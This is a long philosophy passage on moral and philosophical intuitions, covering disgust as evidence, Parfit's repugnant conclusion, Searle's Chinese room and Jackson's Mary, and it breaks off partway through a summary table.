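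Premise 3 is a moral claim, and no study of evolution or the brain could establish it. This point is central to Selim Berker's 2009 reply to Singer and Greene, which mainly addressed their larger argument against intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the verdict that one may not push a man off a footbridge. Greene's brain scans had suggested that emotion plays a greater role in that verdict than in the one about the switch, because the killing is up close and personal. Berker answered that this discredits the verdict only if closeness is morally irrelevant, and that philosophers can judge its relevance only by relying on moral intuitions, so the science contributes very little to the argument. He added that evolution presumably also shaped our concern for other people's welfare, so an argument from origins alone would threaten utilitarianism too.

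Greene replied in 2014 that the science still matters, because people often don't know what they are responding to. Suppose a study finds that juries give black defendants longer sentences than white defendants for the same crimes. We need a moral premise to conclude that the juries are acting unjustly, but hardly anyone would dispute it. Without the study, we might not have noticed the problem.

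Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise, and Greene is right that such a premise can be much less controversial than the verdict it is used against. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that race shouldn't affect a criminal sentence. Premise 3 is much more controversial, because people think kinship matters morally in many other ways, such as in what parents owe their children. The argument works well against someone who condemns the siblings because of inbreeding and, when reminded of the contraception, can't say what else is wrong. But against Kronqvist and Elgabsi, who think that being brother and sister is itself what matters, the argument assumes what it needs to prove.

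### A prompt, some evidence or a veto

People who argue about whether to "trust" a feeling of wrongness may have different uses for it in mind. One use is to prompt a search for reasons. Royzman's students felt that something was wrong, and when they looked for what it was, they thought of the damage to the relationship and the risk the siblings had taken. Those reasons can be assessed without relying on the feeling. Even Nussbaum could accept this use, since a search that finds no good reason wastes only a little time.

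One can also treat the feeling as a veto that no argument can overturn. Kass comes close to this when he puts the whole burden of proof on the other side. Such a veto may be harmless when it governs only one's own choices, since people don't need an argument to refuse sex with a sibling. It is much harder to defend as a limit on what other people may do, given how often such feelings have been wrong.

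The remaining possibility is that the feeling is some evidence, to be weighed with everything else we know. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the feeling arises for wrong acts and how often it arises for acts that are harmless and not wrong.

Suppose that half of a set of 200 acts are wrong and the other half harmless, and that the feeling arises for 90 per cent of the wrong ones. If it also arises for 60 per cent of the harmless ones, it will pick out 90 wrong acts and 60 harmless ones. The chance that an act is wrong, given the feeling, is then

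90 / (90 + 60) = 60 per cent,

which is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the feeling arises for just 10 per cent of the harmless acts, the chance is

90 / (90 + 10) = 90 per cent.

The feeling arises for the same number of wrong acts in each case, so the difference comes entirely from false alarms, the harmless acts that also prompt it. Kass's examples are all of wrong acts, so they can't show that repugnance is good evidence. Nussbaum's examples are false alarms, but she chose them for that reason, so they don't show how often false alarms occur. To make wrongness 99 per cent likely, which is closer to what a veto would require, the feeling would have to arise for fewer than 1 per cent of harmless acts.

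The result also depends on the starting probability. A reader who has accepted that nobody is hurt might think there is a 20 per cent chance that the siblings did wrong. The feeling would raise this to 27 per cent with the higher rate of false alarms, and to 69 per cent with the lower one.

If ten people independently had the unreliable version of the feeling, their agreement would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 98 per cent. But as with verdicts on Gettier's cases, agreement is much weaker evidence when it has a shared source. Ten people who grew up with the same taboo may provide hardly more evidence than one.

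In these terms, Singer and Greene hold that the two rates are equal for cases like the siblings', so the feeling is no evidence that the act is wrong. The feeling responds to the kinship, which is there whether or not the act is wrong, and Haidt removed the pregnancy, coercion and family conflict that would normally accompany sex between siblings. The same feeling could be a good guide in real life, where siblings can't know in advance that they will come to no harm. Its rate of false alarms could be, say, 10 per cent for sexual acts in general and close to 100 per cent for stories written to contain nothing harmful.

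Nobody knows the actual rates, and measuring them runs into Cummins's calibration problem. We would need some other way to tell which acts are wrong, and people disagree most about the acts for which the feeling is the main evidence. Estimating the rates from history is difficult for a similar reason. We count disgust at interracial marriage as a false alarm because we are now sure that such marriages are fine, but our feelings changed along with our opinions, and people who still felt the old repugnance would have scored the case differently. Our judgement has other support, since the marriages hurt nobody and the bans hurt many people. But when an old repugnance and an argument from harm both count against an act, we can't learn from history how reliable the repugnance would have been alone.

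Some philosophers would say that asking for such rates misunderstands moral intuitions. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* separates intuitions that predict something, such as a chess player's sense that White is winning, from those that express what a person finds compelling as a basic principle. It would be odd, for example, to reject the law of non-contradiction because nobody has experienced a world where it fails. This may fairly describe someone who says she just can't accept sex between siblings and isn't claiming to have detected anything. But then her feeling gives other people no reason to agree with her. If she thinks the siblings really did wrong, and that people who approve are mistaken, she is treating her feeling as evidence of something beyond the feeling itself. It then makes sense to ask how often it misleads her, even though she gets none of the feedback a chess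 player does.

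## Parfit's vast population and whether a repellent result refutes a theory

Someone who stops trusting the feeling that Julie and Mark did wrong can drop it without changing much else in her moral outlook. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit presented a case where everyone has to give up more. He derived a conclusion most people find repellent from principles most people find obvious. Because these intuitions conflict, pointing out that something feels wrong can't settle which of them to give up.

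### Ten billion people or a trillion

Parfit wanted to know what makes one possible population better than another. Suppose that numbers can represent how well people's lives go. A life at 0 is neutral for the person living it, a life above 0 is worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than no life at all. In population A, 10 billion people live at a level of 80. In population Z, a trillion people live at a level of 1, so their lives are barely worth living. The total well-being in each is

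A: 10 billion × 80 = 800 billion
Z: 1,000 billion × 1 = 1,000 billion.

The total view holds that, if other things are equal, the better population is the one with more total well-being. It therefore ranks Z above A, and would do so however good the lives in A were, as long as Z was large enough. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He judged that A is better than Z, and if he was right, the total view is false.

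### The mere addition argument

Giving up the total view doesn't remove the problem, because Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the quality of life*, reaches the same result without it. He starts from the idea that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. On this view, adding 10 billion people at a well-being level of 40 to 10 billion at 80 makes things no worse. If everyone then moves to 65, the worse-off gain 25 each and the better-off lose only 15, which looks like an improvement. So 20 billion people at 65 seem to be no worse than 10 billion at 80. Repeating these two steps leads to ever larger populations with ever lower levels of well-being.

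"No worse" is weaker than "better", and Parfit thought the enlarged population might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) supports the stronger claim by making the original people slightly better off when the others are added. His argument also needs only two steps. The table adapts it to the figures above.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
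|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 81, and 990 billion others at 0.1 | 909 billion | about 0.9 |
| Z | The same trillion people as in A+, all at 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |

1. A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, because the same people have a higher total, a higher average and complete equality.
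3. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. Therefore Z is better than A.

Huemer defends premise 1 by asking what each person would choose out of self-interest. The original people would choose A+ because they gain a point, and the others would choose it because they would rather have a slightly good life than none. If a critic replies that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, then only the original people count, and they still gain. As for premise 3, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money.

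Applied here, Premise 2 means that 10 billion people fall from 81 to 1 so that 990 billion can each gain 0.9. A reader may well hesitate to accept that, even if the premise looks harmless as a general principle. Each step in Parfit's longer version is easier to accept, which makes it harder to say where to stop.

The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that the argument is a problem for anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks we have some obligation to improve the world when we can do so with modest sacrifice and without violating anyone's rights.

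### Rejecting a premise

Budolfson and Spears (2022) explain in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs have shown no theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other plausible principle. A philosopher who rejects the total view must therefore also say which other principle she gives up.

One option is to judge populations by their average well-being. Premise 1 then fails, because the average falls from 80 to about 0.9. But suppose 1,000 people live at 80. Adding one person who suffers at −10 lowers the average only to 79.9, while adding 1,000 people with lives worth living at 10 lowers it to 45. Judged by the average, it is therefore better to create the sufferer than the 1,000 people.

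Another option is to count a life as improving the world only if it is above some critical level, such as 10, and as making the world worse if it is below. Each life then contributes its level minus 10. Population A scores 700 billion and Z scores −9,000 billion, so A is better. But 10 billion people in torment at −100 score −1,100 billion, so this view also ranks them above Z, where a trillion people have lives worth living.

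Parfit preferred to reject premise 2. He thought losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, could make an outcome worse even if people gained a great deal overall. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on. It's hard to see which step in this series would be a loss that no number of lesser goods could make up for.

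The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin question premise 3 instead. Rachels thinks that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, although a longer duration can always make up for a slight loss of intensity. Huemer suspects that we can't grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last. When he shortens the ecstasy to one second, a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better.

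At least one related argument for the repugnant conclusion fails. In 2016 Parfit assumed that a large enough increase in numbers can always make up for a slight fall in well-being, and inferred that enough such falls would lead to Z. *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* (Broome 2025) shows that this doesn't follow. The level could fall from 80 to 79, then to 78.5, then to 78.25, with each drop half the size of the last, and never reach 78. The helicopter rotor that Norton discusses involves a similar mistake about where an endless series leads. Broome's point doesn't affect Huemer's argument, because it reaches Z in two steps.

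### Reasons to distrust the feeling

The remaining response is to accept the repugnant conclusion, as Huemer and the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö do. Since Huemer gives some weight to how things seem, he needs a reason to doubt that A is better.

First, readers may be asking which population they would rather belong to, which ignores how many people get to live at all. Tännsjö suggests that it is fairer to compare a certain life in Z with a small chance of a life in A. With the figures above, A has room for only one in a hundred of the trillion, so the choice is between a certain life at 1 and a 1 per cent chance of a life at 80. On average that chance is worth 0.8, slightly less than the certain life. Barrington, in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, reports a proof by the philosopher Jacob Nebel that, given some plausible assumptions, the repugnant conclusion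 follows if a guaranteed mediocre life is better than a small enough chance of a great one.

People also imagine huge numbers poorly. Imagining a trillion people is much like imagining a billion, so the size of Z's population, which is supposed to make Z better, hardly affects how people feel about it. People are also bad at adding up tiny amounts. Huemer gives the example of a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

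These are good reasons for doubt, but the total view has the same implication in small cases. It implies that a thousand people at 1 would be better than ten people at 80, and a thousand people would fit in a large theatre. If a reader prefers the ten, the size of the numbers can't fully explain that preference, though trouble with adding up small amounts might be part of the explanation.

Readers may also picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, suggests that the ups and downs of many ordinary lives add up to a welfare level of about 1. He imagines A as 10 billion blue whales that feed contentedly for eighty years, and Z as billions upon billions of people who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third miserable and a third happy. He doubts that anyone would find it repugnant to prefer those people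 to the whales.

Parfit imagined a drabber world, where most of the good things in life have gone and what remains is "muzak and potatoes". He granted that the conclusion is less repugnant if people in Z keep some of the best things. Tännsjö replies that the complaint is then about losing those things, and that the repugnance counts against the total view only if it survives every way of filling in the story. That requirement is too strong, because the total view covers every case, so a single clear counterexample would refute it, as Tännsjö acknowledges, just as one case like Smith's refutes a definition of knowledge. But he has shown that readers who recoil from Z should check whether they are reacting to the low level of well-being or to the loss of the best things.

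### How people judge such populations

Psychologists have recently begun to study these verdicts. In one of the nine experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans to compare 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100, the greatest bliss imaginable, with larger but less happy populations. They told some participants to answer quickly and others to think hard. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (the smaller population is definitely better) to 7 (the larger one is definitely better), with 4 meaning equally good.

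| Larger population | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

People preferred a thousand blissful lives to a billion that were halfway to bliss. The experiment didn't include lives at a happiness level of 1, but Caviola and colleagues reasonably expect that the preference would be at least as clear. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion moved the answers by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Either poor imagination or a sincere belief that average happiness matters more than total happiness would explain such a small change.

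Of the 622 people who signed up, 96 also misread the scale, thinking that someone at 0 would be extremely unhappy when 0 meant neither good nor bad. This supports the suspicion that people picture slightly good lives as bad ones. But the mistake can't explain the whole preference, because Caviola and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis and found the same pattern with or without them.

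Another of their experiments bears directly on mere addition. Participants compared 1,000 people at 100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at 10, who lived too far away for the groups ever to meet. On average they preferred the smaller population. But when the researchers asked in general terms about new people who are happy, though less happy than the average, participants said it would be good for them to exist. More than a quarter contradicted themselves in this way. The principle behind premise 1 therefore attracts people when they consider it in the abstract and loses some of its appeal in a concrete case. (Huemer's version, where the original people also gain, may do better.)

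The same experiment gives a reason to distrust the concrete verdicts. Other participants compared 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −10. They tended to prefer the larger population, even though it contains more suffering. Hardly any philosopher would defend that verdict. A habit of comparing averages would produce it, and would also produce the preference for a smaller, happier population. Quick answers followed the averages more closely than reflective ones.

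In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein summarises two commissioned reviews and calls the research a strong start that needs follow-up.

### The statement of 2021

Philosophers spent decades looking for a theory that would avoid the repugnant conclusion without implying anything worse. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers declared that this search had received too much attention. They agree that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that its other properties may prove decisive, and that the conflict among plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They don't say whether the conclusion is true, or whether avoiding it would count in a theory's favour.

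The signatories reached this position for different reasons. Some accept the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning before we know how to rank populations. Some note that real choices never involve populations of unlimited size, so rival theories may agree in practice. Zuber and colleagues quote a late paper in which Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because a strong argument can't be dismissed merely by calling its conclusion implausible.

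Critics objected more to the form of the joint statement than to its claims. In *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed with every claim but thought that philosophers should argue with one another instead of circulating something like a petition. Another saw it as an appeal to authority. A third objection was that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally eminent people might be ready to sign the opposite. Defenders replied that the arguments had been in print for years and that journals rarely republish old arguments, even widely ignored ones. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, answered that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields.

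The critics are right that 29 signatures add little evidence, since the signatories had mostly read the same literature. A better argument for the signatories' position is that every known theory has some repellent implication. A philosopher can still reject any theory that has this one, but she needs to explain why her intuition about Z is more secure than the intuitions she gives up to keep it.

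Accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't end the conflict either. On the total view, a population of 10 billion people in torment at −100 and two trillion people at 1 is also better than the 10 billion people in A, since the totals are 1,000 billion and 800 billion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the very repugnant conclusion. In *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003), he proves that no theory can avoid it and also meet four other conditions he thinks an adequate theory should satisfy.

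### Reflective equilibrium

The usual method for resolving such conflicts is to adjust principles and verdicts on cases until they fit each other, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, credits the philosopher Nelson Goodman with introducing the method in 1955, though not the name. Goodman asked what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that we change a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. He admitted that this looks circular, but thought that agreement between rules and accepted inferences was all the justification either needed.

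John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium in 1971 and applied it to justice. He started from considered judgements, which people make in conditions that are unlikely to distort their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that these judgements can be about anything from a particular situation to a first principle. So neither the verdict that A is better than Z nor the premises of the mere addition argument automatically take priority.

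Huemer proposes that an intuition is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with others that are firm and widely shared, if a known bias would explain it, if several independent arguments count against it, and if no satisfying theory supports it. He thinks the preference for A meets all of these conditions. His case is strongest on bias. It is weaker on conflict with widely shared intuitions, because many of Caviola's participants rejected a simple case of mere addition.

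The standard objection is that the method may only make prejudices consistent. People who despise some group could bring their principles and verdicts into perfect agreement and be no nearer the truth. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that a proper search also takes in background theories and other people's beliefs, which help remove bias from the starting judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even the judgements Rawls treated as fixed points remain open to revision.

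This reply works when people have outside information that conflicts with their prejudice and are willing to use it. Someone who learns that her preference for A barely changes with the number of people in Z has such information. But if a whole society shares a prejudice, other people's beliefs won't correct it, and the society's background theories may have developed to support it.

Two careful people can also reach different equilibria. Huemer kept the principles and gave up the verdict on Z, while Parfit kept the verdict for most of his career and looked for a principle to give up. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* answers that every way we have of choosing between theories depends on judgements. Even so, some judgements are better supported than others, and evidence about what produces them can favour one equilibrium over another. At present that evidence supports Huemer's doubts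 about the feeling more than it supports the total view, since a reader can distrust her reaction to a trillion lives without knowing how much each life adds.

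## Searle's Chinese room and how a story can steer the verdict

Huemer and Tännsjö distrusted the usual verdict on Parfit's vast population partly because readers are bad at picturing so many people. Critics made a similar complaint about the American philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room full of Chinese symbols, saying that readers imagine something far simpler than the story requires and that a different telling would lead to a different verdict.

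### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the view, which he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands things rather than merely simulating understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger would answer no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants.

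Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols that people pass in with symbols to pass back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the symbols they pass in "questions" and the symbols he passes back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, but he knows what the English words mean.

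1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program.
3. Searle doesn't understand Chinese.
4. Therefore running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument covers any program, because a person could in principle follow any program's rules in the same way. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as one, and he allows that something made of other materials might also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he holds that no program could provide those powers, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols (syntax) and not with their meanings (semantics).

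In 1980, no program could hold a proper conversation in Chinese. Many now can, so step 2 no longer requires an imaginary program. But that doesn't settle whether these programs understand what they produce.

### Whether the whole system understands

According to the most common objection, the systems reply, Searle is wrong to focus on the man, who is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and the paper he works on. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, and premise 1 is false because someone can carry out the steps of a program without being the thing that is supposed to understand.

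Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

In *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Robert Damper discusses the philosopher Jack Copeland's objection to Searle's logic. Even if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the whole system doesn't, just as a clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan while the organisation he works for has some. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules, which would put the system inside him, but this assumes that if a person can't do something, no part of him can. That isn't generally true either, since part of your brain works out distances by comparing the images from your two eyes, even if you know no geometry.

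Dennett made a related point in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. A man can enjoy a pizza even though no part of him does. Dennett thought that, in the same way, we can't conclude that a whole system doesn't understand Chinese just because none of its parts do.

Searle had considered whether the man might contain a Chinese-speaking subsystem. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also complained, fairly, that defenders of the systems reply assume that the system understands. Copeland's point shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands anything.

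In another reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot and handle symbols from the camera without knowing where they came from. He also pointed out that anyone who thinks understanding requires a camera and limbs already accepts his main claim, that a program alone isn't enough.

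To conclude from the man's failure to understand Chinese that the system doesn't understand it either, Searle must also assume that the system understands no more than the man does. His main support for this is that the alternative sounds absurd. He found it hard to imagine how anyone could believe that "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper might understand Chinese".

### An intuition pump

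Dennett thought this sense of absurdity came from the way Searle told the story. He introduced the term "intuition pump" in his 1980 reply to Searle, and *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects many of his later remarks about it. Dennett's co-editor Douglas Hofstadter thought the phrase "bits of paper" made readers underestimate the size of the program by many orders of magnitude.

Some arithmetic supports him. A language model with ten billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, does roughly twenty billion additions and multiplications to produce one short word. A person doing one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 600 years per word, whereas Searle's readers are more likely to picture a man leafing through a manual.

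When Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in 1981, Hofstadter's commentary misquoted the phrase as "a few slips" of paper. Searle protested that this completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett later answered that if such a small change makes so much difference to a thought experiment, readers ought to know about it. (An author can of course resent being misquoted without thinking that the wording affects the verdict.)

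Dennett didn't intend "intuition pump" as an insult, though some readers took it as one. He wrote in 2013 that he loved intuition pumps, and that some were excellent, some dubious and only a few "downright deceptive". In a talk for Big Think, he compared them to Aesop's fables, because both are stories with a moral, and called them "persuasion machines".

One of his own examples is a young child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that doctors make people better but not that someone could be a fake doctor. It seems arbitrary to pick a point at which she understands the sentence, so understanding appears to come in degrees. The verdict doesn't depend on the child or the profession, since an adult who says that her neighbour is an actuary could be in the same position.

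Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees. He said he understood stories in English, less well in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. He insisted only that the Chinese case is clear. Damper is less sure that it is. He learned his multiplication tables by rote, and felt he understood multiplication better the more he used them. But he admits that a pupil has a teacher who explains what the numbers are for, while the man in the room doesn't even know he is answering questions.

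### Changing one detail at a time

Dennett's test for an intuition pump, which he credits to Hofstadter, is to "turn all the knobs", changing the details of the story to see whether the verdict changes too. If the verdict changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, that detail may have been producing it. Hofstadter and Dennett suggested five details to vary in Searle's story.

| Detail | As Searle tells it | Another setting |
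|---|---|---|
| Material | A man, rules and paper | Computer chips or living neurons |
| Likeness to a brain | Only the answers match a speaker's | Every nerve signal has a counterpart |
| Size | Bits of paper | A vast library of rules |
| Who or what does the work | An English-speaking man | A mindless mechanism |
| Speed | Not stated | Tens of billions of steps a second |

A normal conversation with the language model above would require roughly the speed in the last setting. Searle invites readers to put themselves in the man's place, but Hofstadter objected that anyone who worked that fast wouldn't be human. Damper reports the standard defence, that speed is irrelevant in principle. He replies that Searle claims to know what it would be like to do this work, and that nobody can know this.

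The test is more useful if it treats the man and the system separately. If the man works faster or has more rules, it seems just as clear that he doesn't understand Chinese, because he still has no way to find out which symbol means "hamburger". The verdict on the system, which is the one Searle needs, depends much more on the details he chose. It sounds silly to say that a man and some paper together understand Chinese, but less silly once a reader imagines a system that takes billions of steps a second and draws on a huge store of information about restaurants, people and jokes.

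The man in Searle's room convincingly reports that he doesn't understand Chinese, but his report is only about himself. If a motor looked up the rules instead, nobody in the room could make such a report, and the reader would have to ask whether the whole machine understands Chinese, which is the question she started with.

In reply to the suggestion that a program might copy every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two nerve cells). He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. But if living neurons replace the pipes and no man is needed, the system is a Chinese speaker's brain, and the speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron does. Searle can reply that neurons have causal powers that pipes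 lack. He may be right, but nothing in the story supports this claim, so the support would have to come from a theory of the brain.

The main limitation of Dennett's test is that it can show that a verdict depends on a detail, but not whether the detail should matter. Some details should. For example, a verdict that a drink is safe should change if someone replaces the water with bleach. Hofstadter and Dennett accepted that deciding which version of a thought experiment to trust takes "delicate judgment".

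Dennett therefore concluded only that the room failed to prove strong AI impossible, not that any existing program understood anything. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle demanded to know which of three premises Dennett rejected: that programs are purely formal, that minds have meanings, or that formal rules are not enough for meaning. Dennett replied that he had already exposed the tricks that made the story work. Searle was entitled to a more direct answer, and the obvious premise to dispute is the third. It may well be true, but the room was supposed to be the reason for believing it.

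### Mary and the blue banana

Dennett used a different method against Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, watching a black-and-white television. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees something red.

1. Before leaving, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
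2. When she first sees red, she learns a new fact about colour vision, namely what it is like to see red.
3. Therefore some facts are not physical facts.
4. Therefore physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

In 1991 Dennett gave the story a new ending. Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She immediately objects that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She explains that she already knew exactly how each colour would affect her nervous system, including what thoughts it would cause, so she could tell from her own reactions which colour she was seeing.

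This is a counter thought experiment, like Mach's reply to Newton's bucket. Dennett claimed only that Jackson's version doesn't prove Mary learns something, not that his own proves she learns nothing. He thought readers imagine that she knows a great deal about colour, because nobody can imagine knowing everything physical about it. Similarly, imagining someone who is extremely rich is a poor way to work out what would follow if she owned everything.

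Dennett's ending weakens confidence in premise 2, but it doesn't show Mary working out in advance what blue looks like, which he thinks complete knowledge would have let her do. She names the colour after seeing the banana, by noticing how she reacts. She might have managed that without knowing beforehand what blue looks like, much as someone could identify a fruit she has never tasted from a list of its effects.

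Paul Churchland raised another objection, that "know" changes meaning between the premises, from knowing facts to being acquainted with a sensation. If so, Mary could gain something by seeing red without learning a new fact. Jackson answered that what matters is what she knows, not what kind of knowledge it is.

### Why Jackson gave up his argument

Jackson abandoned the argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, though other philosophers still defend it. Jackson told Garvey (2011), in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, that he had been a dualist, someone who thinks the mind is not wholly physical, long before he thought of Mary. He found dualism intuitively obvious and wanted an argument that physicalists would find hard to resist. He wrote the first draft for a lunchtime talk to psychologists who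 wanted to hear from one of the few remaining dualists. This fits Dennett's description of an intuition pump as a way to persuade others of something its author already believes.

Jackson changed his mind because of what accepting the conclusion committed him to. He thought science left no room for non-physical features of experience to affect anything physical, so they couldn't have caused him to write that physicalism leaves them out. He had once explained why this was acceptable, but came to see his explanation as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". The problem is close to a debunking argument against his own view, because he would have written the same paper whether or not those features existed.

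For a while Jackson believed that the argument must contain a mistake but couldn't find it. He eventually decided that experiencing red means representing an object as being a certain way, for example as strikingly similar to blood and strikingly different from the sky. If objects really are that way, Mary could have known it in the room under another description. If they aren't, colour is an illusion and she has learned nothing true about them. Jackson said he held the second view only some of the time.

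Garvey wasn't entirely convinced by this new reply. He felt that something was wrong with the original argument but didn't know what. Jackson's change of mind doesn't prove that the argument fails, since an author has no special authority over whether an argument works. But Jackson had good reason to doubt the verdict before he could say what was wrong with it. In terms of reflective equilibrium, he gave up one intuition because it conflicted with too many of his other beliefs.

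### Thagard's case against counting verdicts as evidence

The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard goes much further than Dennett. In 2014 he accepted that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses and reveal flaws in theories, but argued that they do harm when people treat them as evidence that a hypothesis is true. He holds that evidence should be reliable, repeatable, obtainable by different people, and causally connected to what it is evidence about. He thinks intuitions are poorly suited to meet these standards.

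Thagard's reason comes from cognitive science. Fehige and Stuart (2014), in *Introduction*, explain that on his account the brain makes sense of a story by representing its elements, combining them, and letting rival interpretations compete. This produces a feeling that a claim is true or false, or that something is good or bad. How accurate this feeling is depends on whether the person has relevant experience, which Thagard thinks people almost never have in philosophy.

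This is a strong objection to the usual verdicts on Mary and on Searle's system. Nobody has met a person who knows every physical fact about colour, or learned from experience which kinds of system understand language and which only appear to. But the objection doesn't apply to some other thought experiments, because their readers have the relevant experience. Galileo's readers have seen plenty of objects tied together. Gettier's readers have spent their lives judging who knows what, and the surveys of the hospital story found similar verdicts in many countries. Those verdicts may still be wrong for other reasons.

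Thagard also attacked Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Putnam judged that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. He concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. Thagard endorsed the objection that no other chemical could behave as water does.

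A commenter on *Be careful with thought experiments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that the chemistry is easy to replace. Suppose that the animals people call "cats" on Twin Earth are really sophisticated robots. The word "cat" would still refer to different things on the two planets. Another commenter used a jar of clear liquid that everyone calls water until it spills and eats through the desk. People then say that it was never water, not that the word used to cover it. The last example could happen in any laboratory, and competent speakers have plenty of experience with corrections of this kind. Putnam's verdict therefore passes Dennett's test, and it doesn't depend on the impossible chemistry that Thagard objected to. (Some of the other commenters rejected Putnam's theory of meaning anyway.)

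In other cases the conclusion rests on a proof. *Thought Experiments can be Harmful*, which criticises Searle's room, counts Alan Turing's 1936 paper as a successful thought experiment. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and proved that no such machine can determine, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. To apply this result to people, he also had to claim that the machine can carry out any calculation a human clerk could do by following rules. He supported this claim by analysing what such a clerk does with pencil and paper, and other mathematicians arrived at the same class of calculations from quite different definitions. The clerk does much the same work as the man in Searle's room, but Turing's result depends only on which symbols the clerk writes, so nobody has to judge whether he understands them.

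## What the cases have in common, and good and bad reasons for rejecting a thought experiment

Each of the eight main cases depends on a verdict of some kind, unlike Turing's proof, which doesn't require one about what the clerk understands. The table compares where the verdicts come from and how well the cases have held up.

| Case | Target | Source of the verdict | Possible check | How it fared |
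|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's falling bodies | How weight affects falling | Experience of things tied together | Observing falling bodies | Refuted Aristotle's rule, but didn't establish that all materials fall alike |
| Rod and slot | Whether moving bodies contract | Everyday ideas about "the same moment" | Calculation from relativity | Failed, because a hidden premise is false |
| Einstein's pair of particles | Whether quantum theory is complete | Quantum predictions plus locality | Bell experiments | Exposed a real conflict, but the experiments count against locality |
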